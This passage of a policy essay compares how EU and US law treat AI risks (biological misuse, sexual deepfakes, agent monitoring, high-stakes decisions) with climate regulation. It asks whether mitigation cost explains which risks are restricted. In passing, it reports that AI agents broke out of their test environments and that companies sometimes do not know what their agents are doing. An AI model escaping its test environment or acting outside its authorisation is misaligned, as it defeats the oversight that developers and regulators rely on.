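The AI Act has no comparable ban on models that help people make biological weapons, although Anthropic's filters against such help add only about 1 percent to its computing costs. Instead, it gives general duties to companies that sell very capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. These companies must have outside experts test their models, monitor them after release and report incidents, as Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

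Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers make the duties stronger than disclosure requirements alone. But no test result automatically stops a release, so any restriction depends on officials deciding to act.

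So far regulators have mainly asked questions. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the agents that had broken out of their test environments. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing unnamed Bloomberg sources, says formal investigations could begin in December or January.

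The same duties therefore apply to a 1 percent filter against biological misuse and a 20 percent monitor for agents, which is hard to explain by cost. Legislators may see less need for a specific rule on biological misuse because leading developers already filter biology questions voluntarily. Disclosure also costs about the same whatever the risk. A developer that spends $10 million a year on testing and reports pays that sum whether the remedy costs $0.4 million a month, like the filter in the earlier example, or $50 million, like the delay. Legislators can therefore require disclosure even when they would find a limit too expensive.

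### Why the EU postponed its rules on high-stakes decisions

The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Union justifies the postponement in the regulation by citing late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities and the risk of "a significant increase in implementation costs".

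Cost was therefore an official reason for the delay, as it was for the slower phase-out of free allowances. But the costs behind the delay came largely from missing standards. A company that doesn't know what counts as adequate human review may pay for too much or have to redo its work. Cement makers waiting for carbon pipelines have a similar complaint. Standards won't lower the cost of the reviewers, and White & Case says the extension does not materially reduce the work required. If the standards are ready on time and legislators postpone the rules again, the cost of checking decisions will be a more likely reason than missing standards.

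The law also favours systems that reach the market early. A company that has sold one unit of a system before the duties begin can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid rules that apply to a rival launched two months later. Britain's 2009 rule on coal plants similarly spared existing plants.

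### Disclosure laws and proposed limits in the United States

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026. The main bill on advanced models, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's provisions for audits and incident reports, and says the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The suspension power would be a real restriction, but it would apply only in an emergency.

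Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, wants to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Other Democrats want to ban recursive self-improvement, at least until safeguards exist. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills.

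States have acted sooner. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. New York's RAISE Act for frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. In September, AP reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

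| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure, testing or audits | Limit on what companies may build or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual images | In force | None needed for the ban | No sale without adequate safeguards |
| EU duties for very capable models | In force | Outside tests, monitoring, incident reports | Commission may restrict a model's access to the market |
| EU rules on high-stakes decisions | Start in 2027 and 2028 | Assessments, monitoring after sale | No sale of systems that fail the requirements |
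| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits, incident reports | Emergency suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Planned bill | None in the main provisions | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and the government could order it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | None in the main provisions | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists |

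Among the rules discussed here, the only outright ban in force covers the risk that is cheapest to reduce. The strictest proposals for the risk that is most expensive to reduce, AI systems acting outside their authorisation, are still bills. These rules support the view that cost explains which risks the law restricts, but the treatment of biological weapons does not.

A failed bill in Utah is stronger evidence against the cost explanation. HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. If a company with that revenue needed ten employees at $300,000 each to comply, it would have spent 0.6 percent of its revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without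 dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Party control helped explain American methane rules, but it cannot explain this failure, because the bill's author was a Republican, like the president.

### Competitors, victims and the wish for one rule

Fear of losing to competitors could explain both the missing limits and the White House's hostility to state laws. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made the pledge voluntarily and on its own, so it could have lost customers by keeping it while its rivals carried on.

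Losing ground to competitors is one of the four components of mitigation cost, though, so that cost already includes this fear. A law that binds every developer reduces that component, much as the border charge reduces carbon leakage. The EU's rules apply to any company selling there, including the American firms that dominate the field. European legislators could therefore restrict AI without handing the home market to foreign rivals, although Newsit reports that Trump has accused them of using technology laws to target American companies.

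Identifiable victims explain the ban on sexual images better than cost does. *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), a report in the French magazine Entrevue, cites a study that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to pornographic deepfakes, so legislators could see the harm among their own colleagues. An engineered disease that has not yet appeared has no identifiable victims, and the law regulates that risk more loosely even though the filters are cheap. Still, the ban on sexual images alone does not show which explanation is right, because its safeguards are cheap as well.

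Public worry is less closely linked to the law. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job loss and 27 percent about rogue AI. Yet none of the rules in the table limits the use of AI to replace workers. The essay also reports that a call to address AI's effects on children drew the loudest applause at a UN meeting on AI, which better fits the explanation based on victims.

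Like shipowners, technology companies want one common rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

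The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, which would remove much of what the industry stood to gain. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a December panel that "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If CCIA's members oppose the rewritten bill but would have accepted the same audits in a bill that overrode state laws, they care more about uniform rules than about the cost of the audits.

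### Reporting before limits

Climate law offers a precedent for requiring disclosure before setting limits. The EU's methane rules for fuel importers leave almost five years between the first reports and the limit, so regulators can collect data and producers can find their leaks. If AI law followed a similar sequence, incident reports would show which systems fail and how often, and legislators could use that record to set a limit.

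But the methane law already sets a date for its limit. The EU's rules on very capable models and the main American proposals set no date by which reporting must lead to a limit. Without a date, disclosure requirements can end up replacing restrictions.

Reports of AI incidents are also incomplete. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Methane regulators had a similar problem until satellites began to find large leaks. Satellites can't detect what happens inside a developer's computers, so outside auditors would need access to its logs.

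### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has only a handful of leading developers, according to the campaigner's essay. This should make AI easier to regulate, since inspecting a few companies is much simpler than inspecting hundreds of thousands of gas wells. But the advantage may not last. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, are quoted in the essay arguing that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want governments to prepare society for harmful uses as well.

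The timescales for AI are also shorter. Carbon prices came on average 5 to 18 years after other climate policies, whereas the energy researcher writing in Resources describes scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe within several years. Safeguards can also become cheap faster, as Anthropic's filters did between 2025 and 2026, while solar panels took decades.

Acting late on AI could also do more permanent damage than acting late on climate. A government that cuts emissions five years late allows more warming but can still prevent the rest, whereas it cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. In 2014 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of climate catastrophe can justify strong policy, and the Resources essay applies his argument to AI. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, so even an expensive precaution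 may be worthwhile. But there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Weak measurement may be the most serious difference. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes measuring computing power, which cloud companies already meter. Governments would cap the computing available for high-stakes training and make developers hold tradable permits:

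permits needed = computing used × risk multiplier

Suppose two developers each use 10^26 operations, and a permit for 10^18 operations costs $1. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it pays $50 million. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it pays $200 million. The second developer could save money by spending less than $150 million on safeguards that lower its multiplier to 0.5. But someone has to set the multiplier by judging how dangerous a model is, which counting computing power was meant to avoid. Christoph also warns that "compute is not harm" and that developers could split training into smaller runs to stay below a threshold.

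The campaigner also argues that restraint on AI is harder to defend than restraint on fossil fuels, because nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This overstates the difference, because fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy and their benefits were a large part of the case against restricting them.

### Restrict now, or make safeguards cheap first

Supporters of early restriction argue that the risk is approaching quickly and would be permanent. The Resources essay says "efforts to reduce AI risk must begin immediately", because without federal rules no company has an incentive to slow down. Christoph says governments have two to three years before power over AI becomes too concentrated, and argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". The EU's carbon market supports his point about pricing, since it began with too many permits and became stricter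 over two decades, but a weak AI rule might not have that long to improve.

The opposite view is that governments would first pay for better tests and cheaper monitoring and then require them, following the sequencing scholars' motto, "Carrots buy sticks." The EU's amendments follow part of this logic by giving companies "the necessary time for adaptation and implementation". But a delay lowers costs only if someone uses the time to write standards or improve safeguards. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

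The wording of the EU's ban on sexual images offers a way to combine the two approaches. Legislators could require safeguards for AI agents to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk enough, with the standard rising as engineering improves. Even the best available monitoring might not reduce the risk from agents enough, and a company would then have to withhold its system, as OpenAI did voluntarily when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a system is the most expensive safeguard, and neither the EU nor the US Congress has yet passed a law that requires it.
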